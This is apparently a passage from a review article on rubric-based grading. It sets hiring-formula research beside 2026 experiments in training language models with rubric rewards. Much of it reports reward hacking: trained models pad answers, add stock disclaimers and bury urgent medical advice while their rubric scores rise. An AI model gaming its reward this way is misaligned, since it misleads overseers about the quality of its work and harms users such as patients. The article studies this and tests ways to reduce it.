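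Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admission to measure the advantage of formulas over experts. They included only studies that compared both methods on the same outcome, and the formula never used information that the experts lacked. They also allowed for the fact that weights fitted to one group usually predict less well for the next. Formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even when the experts knew the job and the organization.

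The same article reviews earlier research on why this happens. Experts often depart from their usual weighting, for example by counting past accomplishments more heavily for one candidate than for another. Such departures would be worthwhile if they reflected insight into the case, and Sadler thinks that in good assessors they do. But when researchers measured how much experts' predictions added beyond what a linear formula captured, they typically found little or nothing. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgments usually predicts better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's usual weighting consistently.

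### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In most of these studies, experts and formulas made separate predictions. Grading raises a slightly different question, whether a person should be able to see the formula's result and overrule it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that allowed this. The jobs were simple service work, similar to data entry or call-center work, and the median employee left after 99 days. All the firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and they encouraged but did not require their hiring managers to consider the rating.

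The firms introduced the test in different locations at different times, and comparing these locations showed that people hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, meaning cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had employees who stayed 6 to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who faced similar applicants.

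Among the quarter of hires whose output per hour was recorded, there was no sign that managers made exceptions to get more productive workers at the expense of length of service. The study also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed only 4% longer, and that difference was statistically uncertain.

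Hoffman and colleagues did not assign discretion at random, and they could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this should happen less often. Some exceptions may still have been right, because some managers may have had good private information, but on average their errors or biases outweighed it.

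### The broken leg

The best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from Meehl. Suppose a formula predicts, on excellent evidence, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will keep the professor at home and such injuries are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula.

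The bookshop's lease counts as a broken leg in this sense because anyone can check it. A reader who admires the dock notices cannot point to a fact that would convince someone who finds them a gimmick, so their appeal does not count as one.

People also see broken legs that are not there, and the hiring managers were in effect claiming to have found one each time they made an exception. In a made-up example, a grader following a rubric compares 100 pairs of business plans and picks the better plan in 80 of them. Three of the 20 errors occur because the rubric omits a decisive fact. A judge who may overrule the rubric corrects those 3 but also reverses 10 correct results because of details that seemed important, so the number of correct results falls from 80 to 73.

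Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the 3 plans were worth. A call center cares mainly about its average employee, but someone looking for one outstanding research plan among several hundred might accept more mistakes about ordinary plans to avoid missing it. The studies of hiring and admission measure average accuracy, so they are little help in judging that kind of search.

### Model judges with and without a rubric

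Language models now do much of the judging, and they might combine information better or worse than people. Gunjal and colleagues tested them on 3,027 medical questions with ideal answers approved by clinicians. They had a model write a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges ranging from a small open model to OpenAI's o3-mini then scored both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Judges of every size scored the better version higher more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

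The test suits rubrics well because the worse answers were damaged copies, and a checklist catches missing or vague content. No pair required a judge to recognize an excellent answer that succeeded in an unexpected way. The result is good evidence that rubrics help judges notice known faults, which weaker judges otherwise miss, but it is almost no evidence about qualities the rubric doesn't list.

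Training with rubrics also produced better models. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on several thousand HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when its reward was an unguided rating from 1 to 10, 31.7% when its answers were graded against a reference answer, and 35.9% when a rubric guided the grading. When the rubric-writing model did not see a reference answer, the score was 32.4%, so the reference contributed to the gain, but much of the gain did not depend on it.

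Another experiment used medical questions from other sources to compare ways of using the list. Where the table gives two figures, each is for rubrics written by a different model.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no guidance | 24.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.6% |
| Sum of four general criteria, the same for every question | 24.7% |
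| Weighted sum of criteria written for the question | 25.6% and 29.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10 by a judge that has read those criteria | 31.1% and 31.9% |

Having a judge read the list of criteria and give one score worked better than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the single score reached 38.6% and 36.6%, while the weighted sum of verdicts reached 33.3% and 30.3%, no better than the 34.1% from scoring without the list. The science results varied by up to five points between runs, so only the medical comparison is reasonably clear.

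Dawes's findings are hard to apply directly to rubrics, because a model judge given the criteria apparently combined them better than a fixed formula did. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the judge can adjust the balance between criteria to suit each question. The particular weights probably matter little, as Dawes would expect, since removing the importance labels from the judge's list did no harm in a separate test (37.6% without them and 37.2% with them). The judge was instructed to rate the answer by how well it satisfied the rubric, but it could let one serious failure count for more than several small successes.

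The general criteria, which were that an answer be correct, complete, concise and helpful, produced no improvement over having no rubric. If rubrics worked mainly by limiting the judge's discretion, even a general list should have helped somewhat. The judges seem to have needed to know what a good answer to the particular question contains. Scoring against a reference answer, which also provides that knowledge, did about as well as the best rubric method in this experiment, but for a story most of that knowledge does not exist in advance.

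The choice of test may also exaggerate how well rubrics work. HealthBench scores answers against physicians' criteria, so a model that has learned only to cover the points on a list will do well on it. The science questions avoid this problem because they have right answers, but they are not open-ended.

### Agreement between judges

Another common argument for detailed criteria is that different judges will apply them in the same way. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether judges who agree more with each other also agree more with people. Five language models from three companies scored news summaries, medical answers and replies in casual conversation. Han and Kim then had another model rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most to make them clearer and, as a control, rewrite an equal number of other parts.

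On the news summaries, the clearer rubric raised agreement between the judges by 0.069, from about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the other parts barely changed it. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the medical answers and the conversations, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

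Their explanation is that a vague criterion has several possible readings, and a model that clarifies it without any human scores can't determine which one the human raters had in mind. It picks one, and all the judges then apply it. The experiment was limited, since the editing model rewrote only 5 of the 34 medical criteria and came from the same model family as three of the five judges. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that consistent scores are correct.

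Graders can make simple mistakes even on yes-or-no criteria. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer contains no request for more information from the user. In preliminary checks, a small judge model graded an answer that consisted entirely of such a request. The model correctly wrote that the answer failed the criterion, but then marked the criterion as met.

### From job applicants to stories

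The research on formulas gives a strong reason to distrust unaided overall judgment, but it depends on having an outcome to predict. Researchers can check which method more accurately predicted whether an employee stayed or how long a patient lived. A finished story has no such outcome. Sales or prizes might serve as one for a published novel, but both depend on much besides quality, and neither exists when a judge has to score a model's answer.

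In the Oregon study, the outcome was an overall judgment. Faculty members gave each student a single rating after knowing them for one to five years, and an average of between five and six faculty members rated each student. Dawes showed that a simple sum predicted the considered opinion of several well-informed people better than an admissions committee did from application files. That result supports using a sum when the judge knows little and works alone. It gives no reason to prefer a sum to the considered opinion of several good readers, because the study used such an opinion as its standard.

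Dawes thought that formulas could help even where nobody can measure the outcome. For example, a graduate school might want students with "professional self-actualization" but be unable to define it precisely. The school can still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, because it is fairly sure that doing better on each is a good sign. Graders of business plans can often be similarly sure of their criteria, since a plan that estimates its costs is, other things being equal, better than one that does not. For fiction, it is much less clear whether meeting many criteria makes a story better, since more dialogue improves some stories and ruins others.

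Training also changes the thing being measured, which hardly happens in the older studies. Applicants to the Oregon program could not earn different grades once they knew how the formula worked, but a rubric-trained model writes every answer anew and learns from the scores. Suppose ordinary business plans that discuss two risks tend to be better, because careful authors think about risk. A model that earns points for discussing two risks will soon do so in every plan. The criterion then no longer separates careful plans from careless ones, so its correlation with quality in ordinary plans can't be used to judge the model's.

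Hoffman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to skilled jobs with complex tasks, where a manager's private impressions could be worth more. The managers they studied did not generally supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that human reviewers' judgments of scientific proposals contain valuable information about quality that CVs and other quantitative measures do not. Of these findings, this is the closest to grading research plans, and it favors discretion. But the reviewers had read the proposals, and a good checklist for the proposals' contents might have captured some of the same information.

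## Training experiments in which rubric scores rose and answers got worse

A criterion that used to identify good work can stop doing so once a model is trained on the scores it produces. Economists studied a version of this problem in employment contracts long before language models existed, and worked out when paying for the measurable part of a job damages the rest of it. Two experiments from 2026 found similar damage in models trained with rubrics.

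### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask principal–agent analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Paying factory workers by the piece creates the same difficulty, since output may rise while quality falls.

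One of their models concerns a contractor who is renovating a house. The contractor divides effort between t₁, which goes into things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and t₂, which goes into finishing on time. The contract pays

pay = α × measured timeliness + β

where β is a fixed fee and α sets the size of the bonus. The contractor's own cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. With any positive α, shifting an hour from careful work to speed raises the pay at no extra cost, so the contractor shifts every hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner. The best contract therefore sets α to zero and pays a fixed fee, even though timeliness is valuable and easy to measure. The contractor still does some work for the fee, because the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point and don't mind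 how they divide that effort.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same limited effort. A language model doesn't get tired, but the qualities of an answer can compete in other ways. For example, a longer answer can mention more facts, but the reader then takes longer to find the one that matters. Correct spelling and sound advice hardly compete, so rewarding one need not harm the other.

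Developers who train models also have no equivalent of the fixed fee, because a model learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward. They can look for a better measure or train less, but some risk of reward hacking remains. Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's score while moving its answers away from what the score was meant to measure.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

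When a model's rubric score rises but its answers don't improve, the fault may lie with the judge or with the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed an experiment to tell these causes apart. They trained a small open model (7 billion parameters) separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but took no part in training.

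The panel first graded the same answers against the same rubrics as the training judge, so any disagreement was about whether an answer met a criterion. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

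Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred a statement the answer never made, and when the answer covered the right general topic but lacked the specific claim required.

These errors also affected scores on HealthBench, an outside measure. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, saw a similar rise and fall with newer models. In one medical run, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then declined. They reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the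 criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded.

Developers can reduce this kind of reward hacking by using a better judge, but a better judge still applies the rubric it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this limitation next.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

A panel of three models compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those it gave before rubric training, on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred its earlier answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

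The rubric-free judges also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column of the table gives the change for the same two models on HealthBench questions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
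| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training made the answers more complete but, on the first set of questions, worse in every other respect. All three judges independently reported an overall decline. Training with a stronger judge made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall scores in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

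The rubric-free judges did not see the rubric for the question, but their instructions listed the first five dimensions in the table, told them to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter answer with none. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they are bound to make a judge hard on long, error-prone answers. A judge told only to choose the more helpful answer might have preferred the trained model more often.

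The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench. Among prompts with a clear winner both by rubric score and according to the rubric-free judges, the trained model scored higher on the rubric but the judges preferred the untrained one in 33% of cases, compared with 70% on the first set. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary from run to run.

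### Criteria that reward including something

To find out what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize faults, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule, carried 8.6%.

Specific assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, made up almost half of the total weight. Lists, such as three symptoms, made up another 17.9%, and safety disclaimers 8.4%. The trained model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its success on the criteria that penalize faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to nearly any answer without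 knowing anything about the case.

The imbalance is understandable, because a doctor writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or beside the point. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, putting 22.5% of the weight on criteria that penalize faults, which may be one reason the reversal was weaker there.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of .53) and to contain more false claims (.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−.01). False claims apparently increased because the model made more claims overall, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

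All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the rubrics' missing penalties caused the decline, but they did not test this by training a model on rubrics with more penalties.

### Medical answers that covered more and suited the patient less

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also reports that rubric scores rose while answers got worse, and attributes most of this to the way scores on individual criteria are added together. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts from RubricHub, using the usual weighted sum of those scores as the reward. They trained each version three times from different random starting points.

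The experiments used two measures, each scored out of 100. "Coverage" is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses detailed criteria written for each conversation. "Appropriateness" uses a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in training. These test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person, such as whether it clearly states an emergency referral. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

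Training the smaller model raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell to about the same level in the larger model, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, most of the decline had happened by the first test, with appropriateness down from 55.8 to 35.9.

The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times the length of the untrained model's. One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,890-character reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Under one criterion, the answer should recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist, and should not bury the referral in text that could distract a worried parent.

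The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. The measured loss of appropriateness was 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the one used in training, and 28.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agreement with physicians is one way to choose between them. On a large set of doctors' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on a standard measure of agreement, and the average physician scored 0.65. The gap was wider on whether an answer's complexity suited the case (0.45 against 0.57), which matters here because the trained answers were so long. Two judges working without a rubric also chose the untrained model more often, one in 65.7% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 93.6%.

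### How a weighted sum pays for the wrong advice

The researchers attribute this to compensation, meaning that a model can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easier ones. Sadler objected to the same property in the marking of student essays, where it leads to some wrong grades. In training, it also affects what the model learns, because under a weighted sum, a given increase in the chance of meeting a criterion raises the expected score by an amount that depends only on the criterion's weight. If "identifies the emergency" and "reminds the patient to drink water" have equal weights, the same improvement on either one raises the score equally. A small model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to identify the emergency, but it can learn to mention water in every answer within a few training steps.

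The researchers tested this before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. The table also gives the changes under two alternative scoring methods, which group criteria and require an answer to satisfy each group as a whole.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Criteria grouped | Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses |
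|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than a harmless paraphrase raised it. An answer that dropped the advice and named one more item would have scored about six points higher. The needless test did not lower the score because no criterion prohibited it.

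Grouping the criteria almost eliminated the points gained by naming things, but the deletion still didn't lower scores much. Perhaps many of the untrained model's answers were already failing the relevant group, so they had no points there left to lose. The alternatives seem to help mainly by removing the reward for padding, and much less by penalizing vital omissions.

### What changed the result and what did not

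The answers could also have gotten worse because they were too long or because the rubric weights were badly chosen. To test these explanations, the researchers retrained the smaller model several times, changing one thing at a time.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
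| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (the researchers' own method) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment shows that shortening padded answers is not enough to make them appropriate, but it doesn't rule out that length does harm. Reweighting the criteria did not help either, even though the researchers also gave no weight to duplicate and formatting criteria and penalized needless tests.

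The main runs did not penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. When this penalty was added at two lower settings, appropriateness stayed below 28. At the highest setting, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but the model gained less than two points of coverage. The researchers conclude that the penalty worked only by stopping the model from learning.

Changing how the verdicts were turned into a score did help. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10, a simple form of hybrid scoring, recovered 10.7. Both changes raised coverage as well as appropriateness. Gunjal and colleagues had also got better medical results from a single score than from a sum.

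Another comparison shows that rubrics can be used without this damage. RubricHub includes sample answers, each the best of six by rubric score. When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate these answers, its appropriateness score rose well above the untrained model's, to 66.3, and its coverage was about equal to ProRubric's. The sample answers may be better than anything such a small model would write itself, and imitating them lowered its results on a medical exam. Still, using rubrics to choose among a few ordinary answers seems much safer than letting a model search for whatever scores highest.

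### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

ProRubric borrows an idea from clinical protocols, in which a doctor must complete one phase properly before the next one is of much use. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions. A dimension counts as met only if the answer complies with every criterion in it:

dimension met = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

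Each q is 1 if the answer complies with that criterion and 0 if it does not, so a single failure makes the product 0. The score is again a weighted sum, but over dimensions:

score = (W₁d₁ + … + Wₖdₖ) ÷ (W₁ + … + Wₖ)

Here d is 1 or 0 for each dimension, and W is the combined weight of the criteria in it.

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric groups them into four dimensions: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that misses one emergency criterion with a weight of 10 and meets all the others scores 223 ÷ 233, or 0.96, under the ordinary sum. With grouping, it loses the whole emergency dimension and scores 0.75.

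Grouping also changes which improvements are worth learning, because easy points in a dimension that the model usually fails no longer add much to the score. If the criteria are met independently of one another, the expected score rises by the increase in the probability of meeting one criterion, multiplied by the dimension's share of the weight and by the probability of meeting all the others in that dimension. For example, if a dimension has five equal criteria and a quarter of the total weight, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by ten percentage points always adds 0.005 to the expected score under the ordinary sum. With grouping, it adds 0.016 if the model meets each of the other four 90% of the time, and only 0.0002 if it meets each of them 30% of the time.

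A judge using a group of criteria can still check only what they mention, so ProRubric ends each dimension's description with a failure clause. The clause names a fault that makes the whole dimension unmet, whatever else the answer contains. In the car accident example, an answer fails the emergency dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads the whole description, including the clause, and gives one verdict for the dimension.

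The clauses may not add much. Appropriateness was 34.5 without them and 36.8 with them, a smaller gap than the variation between ProRubric's own runs. A version that gave partial credit for each dimension reached 36.3, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential.

ProRubric also fails to recover most of the loss in appropriateness. Its score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's, partly because the untrained model gives short, cautious answers, which do well on appropriateness and poorly on coverage. The researchers attribute the rest of the gap to the method still letting high scores on some dimensions make up for low scores on others. The car accident answer kept three quarters of its marks after failing the most important dimension, and ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. Adding a moderate penalty for drifting raised appropriateness to 48.0 while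 keeping nearly half of the gain in coverage. With the weighted sum, the same penalty gave an appropriateness score of only 27.9.

Grouping criteria can lower an unusual answer's score further. Suppose someone divides the eight bookshop criteria into groups about customers, costs and presentation. Answer B, which told the owners to settle the lease first, explained where staff would pack the orders but estimated no costs. It would therefore lose its credit for the packing, and its score would fall from 0.375 to 0.25. Giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group helps when all the criteria are necessary, but it increases the penalty for leaving one out for a good reason.

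### Missing criteria or adding up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute their reversal to what the rubrics left out. If they are right, developers should write more penalties into their rubrics. ProRubric attributes its reversal to adding up the verdicts on individual criteria, in which case developers can keep their criteria and combine the verdicts differently.

The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* support both explanations. Grouping the same criteria, word for word, recovered almost a third of the lost appropriateness, which missing criteria can't explain. But the researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised it from 36.8 to 43.1,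 so combining the two changes kept most of the improvement from each.

The added criterion had two advantages over an ordinary one. It required nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test, so the researchers do not count it as part of their method. It also had the weight of an average ProRubric dimension. In a rubric of 30 equal criteria with four dimensions, it would count as much as seven or eight of the others combined. In the bookshop example, too, the missing criterion about the lease had to outweigh five others to change the result.

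The training judge did not apply the criterion very well. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 57.1% after the researchers deleted the key sentence, and 81.7% after they added terms from the rubric. The criterion seems to have mostly discouraged extra material and hardly tested for the advice that mattered.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion using general chat prompts. They sorted criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each dimension during training. As the total score rose, scores on conciseness criteria steadily fell. There were few such criteria, so failing them lowered the total only slightly. They then compared answers on each dimension separately and weighted the dimensions equally. This raised the model's results late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 on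 a test that compares whole answers. Adding a reward based on people's overall preferences helped considerably more, which suggests that the rubrics also lacked something that reweighting could not restore. However, the test suits this reward because both are based on overall preferences.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) raises a different objection to the weighted sum, which is that an answer can earn credit for a detail without meeting the requirement that detail depends on. The paper proposes mapping which criteria depend on which, a step that ProRubric avoids by grouping the criteria.

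There is also evidence that how the verdicts on each criterion are combined hardly matters. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judges' verdicts fixed and tried several ways of combining them to choose the better of two finished answers. The plain weighted sum picked the right one 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. Other weightings and tree-shaped sums did so between 71.3% and 73.3% of the time.

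These results can be reconciled. Qian and colleagues graded existing answers, whose writers had not learned to exploit the scoring. A weakness in the formula changes few results under those conditions, much as Dawes found that the exact weights rarely mattered for predicting how students would do. Qian and colleagues also did not test groups of criteria that must all be met. In the training experiment, changing only the weights also had no effect.

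Training weakened familiar qualities, such as brevity, relevance and putting urgent advice first, that any competent doctor would have agreed on in advance. This is good evidence that training with a rubric can harm qualities that no criterion mentions. None of these studies looked for original answers that a rubric had undervalued, so they don't show whether training also discourages new approaches, and medical advice is a poor subject for testing that.

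### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

ProRubric trained separate models for science, general dialogue and writing, and the results differed so much that the medical findings can't be generalized to all open-ended work. The physicians' criteria apply only to medicine, so this comparison used four general ones. An answer should deal with the main request first, adapt to the user's situation, include only material that helps, and separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied these criteria to 200 prompts in each domain. The last two columns of the table show how many points the weighted sum gained in the editing test from an addition to the untrained model's answer.

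| Domain | Untrained score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The fall was largest in medicine, the only domain where a model could earn many points just by naming things. The science rubrics required work such as deriving a threshold energy, so mentioning the right terms was not enough to satisfy them. A model could still earn points by adding correct but unrequested material, and the researchers think this explains the smaller fall in science. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them also recovered very little, so the case against the weighted sum is weaker in science than in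 medicine.

The judges disagreed on whether the science answers had become worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs it could decide. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges valued those qualities differently. Readers sometimes want breadth, and on ResearchQA, a test that rewards thorough surveys of a scientific question, the ordinary weighted sum slightly outperformed ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

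In writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points with the plain weighted sum. Both rubric-free judges agreed that the answers had improved, and together they preferred the untrained model in only 4 of 600 comparisons. The researchers' explanation does not predict this improvement, because the writing rubrics gave about as much credit for unrequested substance as the other rubrics did, and in the editing test such additions made writing answers fail the check for unnecessary material more often than answers in any other domain.

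The researchers suggest that the writing models might work new material into the text, while the others append it at the end. But placement made little difference when they compared the two directly, and they leave the improvement unexplained. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, so it may have had more room to improve there.

The writing score is also limited as evidence about stories, because only about half of the prompts were creative and the rest came from a general writing test. A judge can easily decide whether a business letter deals with the main request first, but separating supported claims from uncertain ones has little to do with whether a story is good.

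## Creative writing scored by criteria and scored as a whole

In a passage by the French writer Annie Ernaux, the narrator remembers dinner in a brightly lit restaurant in Tours, where the staff treated her party with contempt for not being the kind of customers who ordered à la carte. Ernaux reports the mirrors, the food and the resentment in flat prose, without explaining what they meant. The flatness is almost certainly deliberate, since the Swedish Academy praised her "clinical acuity" when she won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022.

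*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) prints this passage by Ernaux beside a language model's version of the scene. The model's narrator announces that this was "not just a meal but the precise moment when social class became visible". When asked which paragraph was better written, the model chose its own. It gave reasons under headings for clarity, emotional depth, imagery and pacing, and called Ernaux's descriptions literal.

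A rubric with criteria for vivid imagery and emotional range would probably have produced the same result. But the model's prompt listed no criteria, so a judge without a list can undervalue flat prose too. One example can't show how often either kind of grading goes wrong. To measure that, researchers need to compare the scores with skilled readers' choices.

### Fourteen questions about a story

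Criteria for fiction can cover qualities other than imagery, such as pacing and endings. *Art or Artifice?* developed 14 pass-or-fail tests for short stories, and *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the wording of several. One test is whether the ending feels earned or abrupt. Others cover whether the balance between scene and summary is appropriate and whether the story compresses or stretches time in a balanced way.

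These tests don't require any particular device, so the ferry story told in dock notices could pass them all. But a judge can't decide whether a story has the right balance of scene and summary without understanding its purpose. Another test is whether the story's elements form a unified, engaging and satisfying whole, which is close to an overall score listed as one of 14 items.

Ten creative writing experts applied the tests to 48 stories. They agreed moderately on individual tests and strongly on the combined results. Stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass a test than stories by expert writers. Experts can therefore use criteria to separate professional fiction from much weaker fiction. However, the models in this 2023 study were far weaker than current ones, and telling two good stories apart is harder.

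The same study found that models could not reproduce the experts' verdicts. Models do much better with simpler questions about a story's features. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labeled 100 stories for features such as completeness, genre, style, tone and whether the story followed the prompt. A model judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. A model can evidently recognize a somber tone about as reliably as a person, but it may still judge poorly whether that tone suits the story.

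### Why model essays outscored student essays in Korea

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays with the 100-point rubric. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote six each, imitating elementary, middle and high school students. The model's essay outscored the student's in 47 of the 48 pairs at the same school level.

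The table shows the criteria that contributed most to the gap and those that most favored the students. The differences come from unrounded averages.

| Criterion (maximum points) | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
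| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
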